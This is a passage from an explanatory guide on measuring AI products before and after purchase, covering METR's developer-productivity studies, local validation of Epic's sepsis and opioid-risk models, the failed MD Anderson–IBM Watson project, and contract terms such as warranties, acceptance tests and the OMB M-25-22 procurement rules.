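METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. Advertising "18% faster" based on this trial would ignore the trial's confidence interval. Critics who still say AI slows programmers down are relying on a study of 16 people using tools from early 2025.

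Developers who turn down paid work rather than give up a tool must value it, and their refusal is stronger evidence of this than praise given to a salesperson. But they may value the tool because it makes work more pleasant. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A buyer who pays by the hour still needs to know whether the work gets done sooner.

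METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold increase in speed, but the median increase in the value of their work was only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes much faster but that add little value, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need.

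METR has reasons to suspect that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

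A newer design compares AI models without asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A buyer could copy this design to choose between two versions of a product. However, the design can't measure the benefit of AI over no AI, and the gain on one easily scored task may not carry over to others.

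Even an accurate report from a user may describe only one stage of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less than that gain would suggest. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check each other's changes. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A programmer at such a firm could truthfully report writing code much faster while the firm delivered only slightly more software.

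A buyer who speaks to a vendor's customers should ask what they measured before and after installation, and who now checks the product's work. The vendor will suggest its happiest customers, so the buyer should also ask the vendor for the names of some who did not renew.

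## Testing a product on the buyer's own cases

Even an honest customer can report only how a product performed on that customer's cases. Buyers who want to know how it will perform on their own cases can run it on those cases and score the results before anyone relies on it. The seven steps are defining the outcome and the moment by which a prediction must arrive, drawing an unselected sample, running the product silently, choosing a threshold, comparing its alerts with what staff already do, checking subgroups, and deciding.

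Hospitals have tested AI products on their own cases most thoroughly for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognize as it develops. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records more than half of American hospitals use, offers a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

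### The outcome and the deadline

Epic built the first version of its model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and defined onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a model built this way learns to find patients whom clinicians have already found. His team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and counted only scores from before a patient met it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. But a hospital that wants to treat patients sooner needs the Michigan AUC.

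The deadline for predictions can matter even more than the definition. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) scored the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations using three different deadlines.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
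| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor has already begun treatment. Before that point, it ranked patients no better than chance.

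Part of the final drop occurs because the model has less data early in a stay, when the median number of clinical orders on record is 22 instead of 79. The researchers also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so reliance on doctors' actions may explain less than half of its drop.

Buyers can check for this problem before running any test by looking through the list of inputs for things that staff do only once they suspect the answer. Epic says its customers can see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*.

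*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. The model's sensitivity was 41.5% if an alert at any time during the visit counted, but 14.7% if sepsis had to follow the alert within six hours. A hospital should pick the time limit before it sees any results, based on what staff would do with a warning and how long that takes.

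Even careful definitions of sepsis differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. The three established definitions they used classed between 1.2% and 2.9% of the visits as sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.94 under the definition the government uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor free to choose the definition after seeing the results could quote the highest AUC.

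The most reliable labels come from experts. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) describes a hospital where a specialist team confirmed every sepsis case as it happened. Few buyers can do this, but they can have a computer apply a written definition to the records and ask clinicians to check a sample (Dutta and colleagues checked 35).

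### An unselected sample and a silent trial

The sample should include every case from a set period that staff would use the product on, and no others. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Few of them had sepsis, and most were probably easy to tell apart from the very sick. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The higher figure would mislead a hospital that wants alerts mainly for patients on its wards.

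Buyers also need to know the true outcomes of cases the product did not flag. Roseville's count of license plate alerts left these cases out. If software can't determine the outcomes from existing records, people have to check a random sample of unflagged cases by hand.

In a silent trial, the product runs on live cases but staff do not see its output. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's revised model this way for more than five months in 2024, storing a score for each patient every 15 minutes. The Michigan study of 2021 was close to a silent trial because it left out hospitalizations in which the score could have triggered an alert. Running the product on live cases also tests its connections to the buyer's systems. For example, a laboratory result may appear on time in an old record even though it reached the software an hour late.

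If staff can see the alerts during a test, the alerts may change the outcome being measured. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the revised model after four health systems had switched it on. They counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason, and the researchers would have scored the alert as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The four systems could not hide the alerts during testing because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. A new buyer can usually test with the alerts hidden, but only until the product goes live.

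The number of true cases determines how long the trial has to run. If the product catches a share *s* of *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error on its sensitivity is about

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

At a sensitivity of 60%, 100 true cases give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 369 give a margin of 5. If 2.9% of visits involve sepsis, as at Mass General Brigham under the Sepsis-3 definition, a hospital needs about 3,400 visits to find 100 cases and 12,700 to find 369. A hospital with 30,000 visits a year would reach the first total in about six weeks and the second in about five months.

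### Choosing a threshold

The Michigan researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. This was their hospital's own setting and was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, flagging 843 of 2,552 (a sensitivity of 33%). Of the 35,903 cases without sepsis, it correctly left 29,775 unflagged (a specificity of 83%). Only 843 of the 6,971 cases it flagged were sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

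The predictive value would be lower at a hospital with less sepsis than Michigan, where 6.6% of hospitalizations involved it. At a rate of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would correctly flag about 7 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 167. Only about 4% of alerts would be correct, so staff would assess roughly 26 patients for each case of sepsis it caught. A buyer therefore needs to adjust a predictive value from another site for how common the condition is at its own.

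Epic's opioid-risk model shows that a model with a high AUC can still miss most cases at the threshold it uses. The model estimates patients' risk of becoming addicted to opioids or overdosing on them within a year. In 2026 Hooker, Rossom and colleagues published a test on 704,764 patients from three health systems. The AUC was 0.815, which they called excellent. But the model classified 99.6% of the patients as low risk and caught only 185 of the 2,362 who went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of addiction (a sensitivity of 7.8%). Its positive predictive value was 6.9%. It was also poorly calibrated, underestimating the risk of the patients who came to harm.

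These figures are consistent because the AUC covers every possible threshold, while clinics use only one. If the scores of people with and without an event followed bell curves of equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.815 and this threshold would catch about 7.7% of events, almost exactly what the researchers found. The patients it flagged had about 20 times the average risk. Under the same assumption, a threshold low enough to flag a tenth of the patients without an event would catch about half of the events, but it would produce about 70,000 false alerts, or about 60 for each correct one. A clinic might accept that if an alert only prompted a short conversation, but probably not if it led doctors to withhold pain relief.

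When a buyer compares two thresholds, the lower one's average predictive value overstates how often the additional alerts are correct. At Mass General Brigham, one threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases with a predictive value of 20%, and a lower one caught 82% with a predictive value of 11%. The lower threshold flags about 24,600 more visits and finds about 1,300 more cases, so only about 5% of the additional alerts, or one in 19, are correct. The hospital has to decide whether finding those 1,300 cases is worth the extra work.

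Epic disputed the Michigan team's choice of threshold. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a score of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to flag more possible cases, and that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity below 33%. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which was 0.63.

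A later study of five hospitals found that Epic's model was more accurate than three simple bedside scores at high thresholds but gave less timely warnings, TechTarget reported. This time Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study's threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used, and that a lower one would have given earlier alerts. Both objections may be fair, but a vendor that hasn't named a threshold in advance can always say after a bad result that the buyer should have used another.

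### Comparing with current practice

A product adds little if it finds only what staff would have found anyway. At Michigan, the model flagged 843 sepsis patients, but 660 of them had received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An alert might have helped the other 183. The model's 6,971 alerts work out to about 38 alerted patients for each of those 183.

Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 patients, who it said "otherwise might have been missed." The argument has some merit. If assessing each flagged patient takes ten minutes, 38 assessments take a little over six hours, a modest amount of time to spend to treat even one life-threatening infection sooner.

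The model was hardly better than chance at finding sepsis patients who lacked timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients whom the model missed still got timely antibiotics, so about 684 did not. In total, about 867 sepsis patients lacked timely antibiotics, and the model flagged 21% of them. It flagged 18% of all patients, and staff who assessed a random 18% would have found about 157 of the 867, only 26 fewer than the model. The Michigan team did not publish this comparison, which depends on the rounded 60%, but any buyer with the same counts can make it.

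The six hours also apply only if staff assess each patient once. If they reassessed a patient every time the score was high, to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments for each case found. Staff who find that most alerts are false may stop responding to them.

Epic said that its system had helped to save thousands of lives and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina. The study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the hospital introduced alerts than before. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because the campaign around the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, of whom 20 die. If greater awareness leads staff to diagnose another 50 mild cases, with one death among them, the death rate falls from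 20% to 14% although nobody has been saved. A hospital could make a fairer comparison by introducing alerts on some randomly chosen wards before others.

### Differences between hospitals and patients

Results from one hospital may not apply to another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. Epic's original sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions at once. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which obtained the range from the researchers. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, since sepsis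 is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

Predictive value alone could lead a buyer to the opposite conclusion. At the hospital with an AUC of 0.54, 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% at one of the hospitals with an AUC of 0.72. If scores again follow bell curves and both hospitals set the specificity at 83%, the predictive value is about 14% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Yet an alert barely raises the probability of sepsis at the first hospital, while it more than doubles the probability at the second.

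The same threshold can work very differently for different patients within a hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's revised model silently at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged 32% of those over 69 but fewer than 1% of those under 34. It also caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group but only 35% in the younger one. Performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups. The hospitals could try a separate threshold for each age group, but the under-34 group had only 54 sepsis cases, so they would need more data to set its threshold well.

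Small groups are a general problem in subgroup checks. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition and 19 under the government's quality definition. A buyer should list the groups it cares about before testing and report the number of true cases in each, because a reassuring result from 19 cases can easily be luck.

Some tools do perform well outside the place where they were developed. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed, had an AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites of a community health system.

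### Epic's revised model and its other tools

Epic released its revised sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3 and let each health system retrain the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits, with both versions scoring patients at the same hospitals.

| Four health systems | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
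| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model improved on the original at every site, and the results agreed with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. The 2021 study is therefore no reason to reject the revised model. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the revised version.

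Even the revised model's headline figures leave out some early sepsis cases. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Many of them probably arrived so ill that doctors needed no alert, but a hospital that expects the model to help when patients first arrive should use the lower figure.

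Tuttle and colleagues showed that results also depend on whether predictions are judged by hospital stay or by hour. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay suits a hospital that uses the first alert to put a patient on a watchlist. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the hourly count is closer to what the nurse will experience. Other hospitals got better results for single predictions, including an AUC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, perhaps because they had retrained the model on their own patients and Tuttle's team had not.

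Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death in the near future (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
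| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Epic's figures held up well for deterioration and for deaths in intensive care, so a buyer can't correct a vendor's figures by subtracting a fixed amount. Differences in the patients studied partly explain some of the larger gaps. Two of the three studies of the End-of-Life Care Index included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because so many of them are seriously ill. The third covered more than 200,000 older adults and found an AUC of 0.82. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models and that it also advises customers to test and adapt its tools locally.

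### Deciding, and sharing the cost

Before the trial, the buyer should write down which results would lead it to adopt the product, adjust and retest it, use it only in some departments, or decline it. For a sepsis alert, the rule might require the product to flag a minimum share of the patients whom staff currently treat late, and set a maximum number of alerts per day. The lower threshold at Mass General Brigham would have flagged about 250 visits a day across nine hospitals, and about 29 of those visits involved sepsis. Managers can more easily judge whether they have enough nurses to respond to that many alerts than whether an AUC of 0.89 is good enough.

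Buyers sometimes keep using a product after it tests badly. Michigan used the original model for its alerts until it switched to the revised one in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. The hospital may have had good reasons, since it could set its own procedures for responding to alerts and no revised version was available in 2021. But a product is hard to remove once staff have built routines around it, which is another reason to test it before it goes live.

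A local test mainly requires staff time. Clinicians who check 200 records at 15 minutes each will spend 50 hours, and analysts will need some weeks to extract and score the data. Answering the 6,971 alerts in the Michigan study, at ten minutes each, would have taken about 1,160 hours in less than a year. A hospital with enough staff to respond to the alerts can therefore usually find the time to test whether they are worth a response.

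Testing is harder for small buyers because they see too few cases. At the rate of Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, a single hospital would need more than three years to collect 369 sepsis cases, while ten hospitals pooling their cases would need about four months.

Wong and colleagues show how hospitals can pool their tests. The four health systems agreed on a definition of sepsis and a common sensitivity of 60%, ran the same analysis separately, and combined the results without sharing patient data. A group of small hospitals could divide the work further, with one writing the database queries and another training the people who check records. Hooker and colleagues saved effort by using data from a clinical trial that was already under way.

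A small hospital can use pooled results to decide whether a product is worth considering, but it still has to set its own threshold. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Even without knowing who had sepsis, a hospital can run the product silently for a few weeks, count how many patients a day exceed each score, and rule out any threshold that would produce more alerts than its staff can answer. The health system UPMC took a related approach with its own overdose model, flagging patients whose risk was at or above the 92.5th percentile of the group used to train it, according to *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. It then tested the model silently for four months.

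## Putting measured performance into the purchase contract

A test on the buyer's own cases is most useful while the buyer can still withhold payment or end the deal, and the contract determines how long the buyer can do so. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid outside firms about $62 million for software built with IBM's Watson to advise on cancer care, and never used it to treat patients. The head of the university system that owns the hospital later said nobody could determine whether the contractors had met their revised targets.

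### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate project from IBM's Watson for Oncology, was meant to read patient records and medical literature and suggest treatments, so that doctors elsewhere could give the same level of care as MD Anderson's specialists. MD Anderson (2013) announced the project in October 2013, and IBM manager Manoj Saxena promised in the announcement that Watson would help physicians "make the best treatment choices". At a news conference, a doctor demonstrated a version loaded with 25,000 leukemia cases (The Texas Tribune, 2013).

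The University of Texas System later audited the purchase, and its findings became public in February 2017. According to Ars Technica, MD Anderson had paid about $39 million to IBM by September 2016 and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for any products that came out of the project. These figures exclude staff time and other internal costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*.

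Most of the contracts went to IBM and PwC without competition. *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017) reports that auditors reviewed six noncompetitive purchases worth $51.4 million and found that MD Anderson had not formally justified two of them, worth about $41.7 million. They also found that the hospital paid invoices in full whether or not the contractor had delivered what it agreed to. Fees were "consistently set just below the amount that would have required Board approval", according to Fierce Biotech. Lynda Chin, who led the project and was married to the hospital's president, did not put it through the IT department's approval process. She told the auditors that it was research and that the IT managers had never asked her to follow their rules.

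The project's goals kept changing. CIO reports that the parties extended the IBM contract 12 times. The adviser began with one group of blood disorders, then added five types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. MD Anderson's doctors tested the leukemia and lung versions internally, but planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place. In 2016 the hospital replaced its medical records software, and nobody adapted the adviser to it. IBM ended its support on September 1 of that year. By then its agreement with the hospital described the adviser as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and banned its use in treating patients except for testing, according to the audit's conclusion, quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*.

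IBM told Forbes that the product "likely could have been deployed had MD Anderson chosen to take it forward". In a statement printed in Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017), IBM correctly noted that the audit had assessed purchasing practices, not the system's value. It added that, "as reported in the state's finding", Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions.

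The auditors got this figure from hospital staff and had not measured it themselves. The staff told them that an internal pilot had come close to 90%, and that the system needed significant updating before further testing. In a Forbes passage quoted by Best Practice AI, IBM said the system agreed with experts 90% of the time, so "accuracy" may have meant this agreement rather than correctness. The accounts don't give the number of cases. If the doctors had tried 50 and the system had got 45 right, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

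The most detailed results come from *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, which the project's team published in 2019. They scored the system's reading of past patients' records with F1, a measure that combines the share of true facts a system finds with the share of its findings that are true. The score was 90% to 96% for facts such as the diagnosis, but only 63% to 65% for facts that depend on time, such as the order of a patient's past treatments. Once the system had a patient profile, it suggested 99.9% of the approved treatments it should have, and 88% of its suggestions were correct. If a contract had promised "90% accuracy" without saying what the figure applied to, IBM could have met it on diagnoses while the treatment histories stayed unreliable.

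William McRaven, the university system's chancellor, accepted that MD Anderson had paid contractors whether or not they delivered. He argued that research goals inevitably change and that this often made the original deliverables irrelevant, but he conceded that the incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether the contractors had met the revised milestones. A research contract can allow for such changes if both sides sign each new target before work on it starts.

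### Making the sales figure a warranty

A warranty is a contractual promise about the product that gives the buyer a claim against the seller if it is untrue. American sales law can treat a specific factual statement, or even a demonstration, as a warranty even if nobody calls it one. Software vendors therefore usually add two kinds of terms to their standard contracts.

A disclaimer removes warranties, often by stating that the vendor supplies the product "as is". An entire agreement clause, also called a merger clause, makes the signed document the parties' whole agreement, replacing anything they said before it. If a salesperson promised 90% accuracy in March and the buyer signed a contract with this clause in May, an American court will generally not let the buyer add the March promise to the contract as a term. The buyer may have chosen the product because of a figure that the vendor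 has no contractual duty to meet.

Fraud is a partial exception, but relying on it is slow and expensive. The British broadcaster Sky hired the technology company EDS in 2000 to build a customer-service system. In 2010 the High Court in London found that EDS had dishonestly claimed to have properly analyzed how long the work would take. The entire agreement clause did not block Sky's claim for misrepresentation, and a £30 million cap on liability did not apply to deceit. EDS's new owner, Hewlett-Packard, settled for £318 million. Sky had to prove dishonesty to escape the cap, so a buyer whose vendor sincerely believed an inflated figure could not have escaped it.

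Writing the figure into the contract is much cheaper. For a system like MD Anderson's, the vendor might warrant that, for at least 90% of consecutive new lung cancer patients, two of three independent oncologists will judge the system's first recommendation appropriate. The warranty would specify that the system takes its data from the hospital's current records software, without manual correction, and would set a separate minimum for treatment histories. The buyer can also attach the vendor's test report and written answers to the contract and state that these documents override the general disclaimer.

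A warranty also needs a remedy. Many contracts limit the vendor's total liability to a year's fees, and some give the buyer no remedy except another attempt at repair. A buyer that wants its money back if the product misses the warranted figure should add a right to a refund and exempt it from the liability limit.

### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a test in the contract that a product must pass before the buyer has to pay. The parties agree on the number of cases, the scoring rules and the pass mark before either side sees a result. The buyer can collect the cases as it would for a local test before purchase, but it needs new ones if the vendor has seen the cases from that earlier test.

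Suppose a vendor claims that its product is right on 90% of cases, and the parties agree on 200 cases. A pass mark of 180 looks natural, but a product that truly is 90% accurate would fail that test about 44% of the time through bad luck. The pass mark has to be somewhat lower. If a product's true accuracy is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least *m* of *n* cases right is

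P(pass) = Σ (from *k* = *m* to *n*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. The table compares a pass mark of 173 out of 200 with one of 42 out of 50.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 173 or more of 200 | Chance of passing with 42 or more of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 94% |
| 85% | 32% | 67% |
| 80% | 1% | 31% |

The longer test wrongly rejects a product whose true rate is 90% about 4% of the time, and passes one whose true rate is 80% about 1% of the time. The shorter test rejects the 90% product slightly more often, but passes the 80% product about 30% of the time.

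Even 200 cases are too few to distinguish 90% from 85% reliably. If the difference matters to the buyer, testing about 470 cases would keep the chance of rejecting a 90% system, or of accepting an 85% one, near 5%. But if 85% would still be worth the price, the buyer doesn't need the extra cases.

Allowing repeated attempts weakens the test. A vendor with a product that gets 80% of cases right has a 67% chance of passing the 50-case test at least once in three attempts, even if the cases are new each time and the product hasn't improved. Reusing the old cases weakens the test further, because the vendor can fix the specific errors the product made on them, as R1's builders did at Digital. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new cases for each.

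A contract may need several pass marks, such as one for sensitivity and another for specificity. But each added mark raises the chance of rejecting a good product. If a good product misses each of five independent marks 4% of the time, it will miss at least one in about 18% of tests. The parties can compensate by testing on more cases or setting the marks slightly lower.

Buyers also need to watch for terms that let a product bypass the test. Some contracts treat a product as accepted when the buyer first uses it in live work, or if the buyer doesn't reject it in writing within a set number of days. If two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 cases, scoring takes 100 hours in total, which a busy department may not manage before a two-week deadline.

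### Paying in stages or by results

An acceptance test gives the buyer little leverage if the vendor already has most of the money. A buyer with a $1 million contract might pay $200,000 on signing, $200,000 when the product is running on live data, $400,000 when it passes the acceptance test and the last $200,000 after six months at the agreed standard. If the product failed the test, the vendor would keep the first $400,000 but not receive the other $600,000.

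Payment milestones need careful wording, because a vendor can complete an activity without achieving a result. In 2017 IBM offered a school district in Stephenville, Texas, two Watson products for 3,971 students, with services estimated at $208,200. Under the offer, completion of the loading and setup work depended on the data and content made available. That suits data loading, but a buyer that ties all its payments to such milestones will pay in full before anyone knows whether the product helps students.

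MD Anderson's contract did include a payment based on results. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, quotes a term requiring the hospital to pay IBM about a third of the value it derived from Watson once the system was in full operation, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. But this came on top of the development fees. IBM received $39 million without delivering a working product, which is more than seven years of the minimum payment, so the results-based part was a weak incentive by comparison.

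The parties could instead have made the next stage of development depend on the results of the last. By Dinsmore's account, the project had cost $2.5 million in consulting fees when its leaders asked the university's regents for another $14 million to cover more types of leukemia. If MD Anderson had first required the system to pass a test on the original disease, the center could have stopped there and lost only a small fraction of what it eventually did.

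"Value" is also hard to measure. A hospital's income may rise because it hired more doctors, and a vendor paid for each alert would profit from raising too many. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director to federal agencies, encourages performance incentives but requires agencies considering them to check that the measures match the outcomes they want and can capture performance before the change.

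### Rights to test and to publish

A buyer may need the vendor's permission to test a product after buying it. Some software licenses forbid performance tests or ban customers from publishing the results. People call these bans DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose team's tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded with a license that barred customers from publishing such comparisons without its consent.

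These bans on publication hurt other buyers most. When the University of Michigan published its results on Epic's sepsis model, hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model and could learn from a test they had not paid for. Under a ban, Michigan could have protected only its own patients.

Vought's memorandum requires federal AI contracts to let the agency monitor and evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The memorandum recommends that this data be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in actual use. Vendors must provide the access and time for these evaluations. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or, if practicable, reproduce.

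Vought asks for less on disclosure. Contracts must not stop agencies from "internally disclosing" the vendor's test methods or results, but the memorandum gives agencies no right to publish them. A city or hospital considering the same product may therefore never learn what a federal agency found.

Hidden test cases can also leak when the buyer runs them on a vendor's servers. Vought requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. This term is mainly meant to protect government information, but it also helps keep test cases usable for the next round.

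### Model changes and exit

An acceptance test applies to one version, and a vendor may replace the model behind a product several times during a contract. The buyer can ask for notice of each change, time to retest, and the right to keep the old version if the new one does worse. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet the performance standard before release, or that the vendor return to the previous version if the new one falls short. Vought is less firm about notice of new features, which agencies "should consider" requiring.

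Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because the buyer can look at the cases where only one version was right. Suppose the old version got 180 of 200 right and the new one got 172. Only one version was right on 20 of the cases, and on 14 of those it was the old one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would occur by chance about 6% of the time. That is grounds for testing more cases before accepting the change.

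The buyer's own changes matter as much. MD Anderson's switch to new records software cut the adviser off from current patient data. A contract can require the buyer to announce such changes too, and settle in advance who will adapt the product and who will pay for the work.

An exit clause lets the buyer leave without losing its data or interrupting its work. It might allow the buyer to terminate if the product misses the standard two quarters in a row. It could also require the vendor to hand over data, logs and corrections in a usable format and keep the service running during the move. Vought requires terms that protect against dependence on one vendor, such as the transfer of data, models and knowledge. Agencies should also set criteria for retiring a system where feasible.

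### Public purchasing rules

Vought's memorandum, known as M-25-22, replaced one from the Biden administration. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts that agencies extend after that date. It does not cover national security systems, the intelligence agencies or common commercial products that include AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. A national contact point added *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) to the OECD's register of AI policies in May 2026, which suggests the memorandum still applied then.

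The strength of its rules varies a good deal.

| Term | What M-25-22 asks of agencies |
|---|---|
| Test products before choosing one | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Regular evaluation during the contract | Required |
| Test data defined by the agency | Required for independent evaluations |
| Test data hidden from the vendor | Recommended for independent evaluations |
| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Required |
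| Standards for new versions, or a return to the old one | Encouraged |
| Payment linked to performance | Encouraged |
| Notice of new AI features | To be considered where relevant |

An agency that monitors a product can therefore comply even if it pays full price and the product performs poorly. The stronger protections depend on what its contract staff negotiate.

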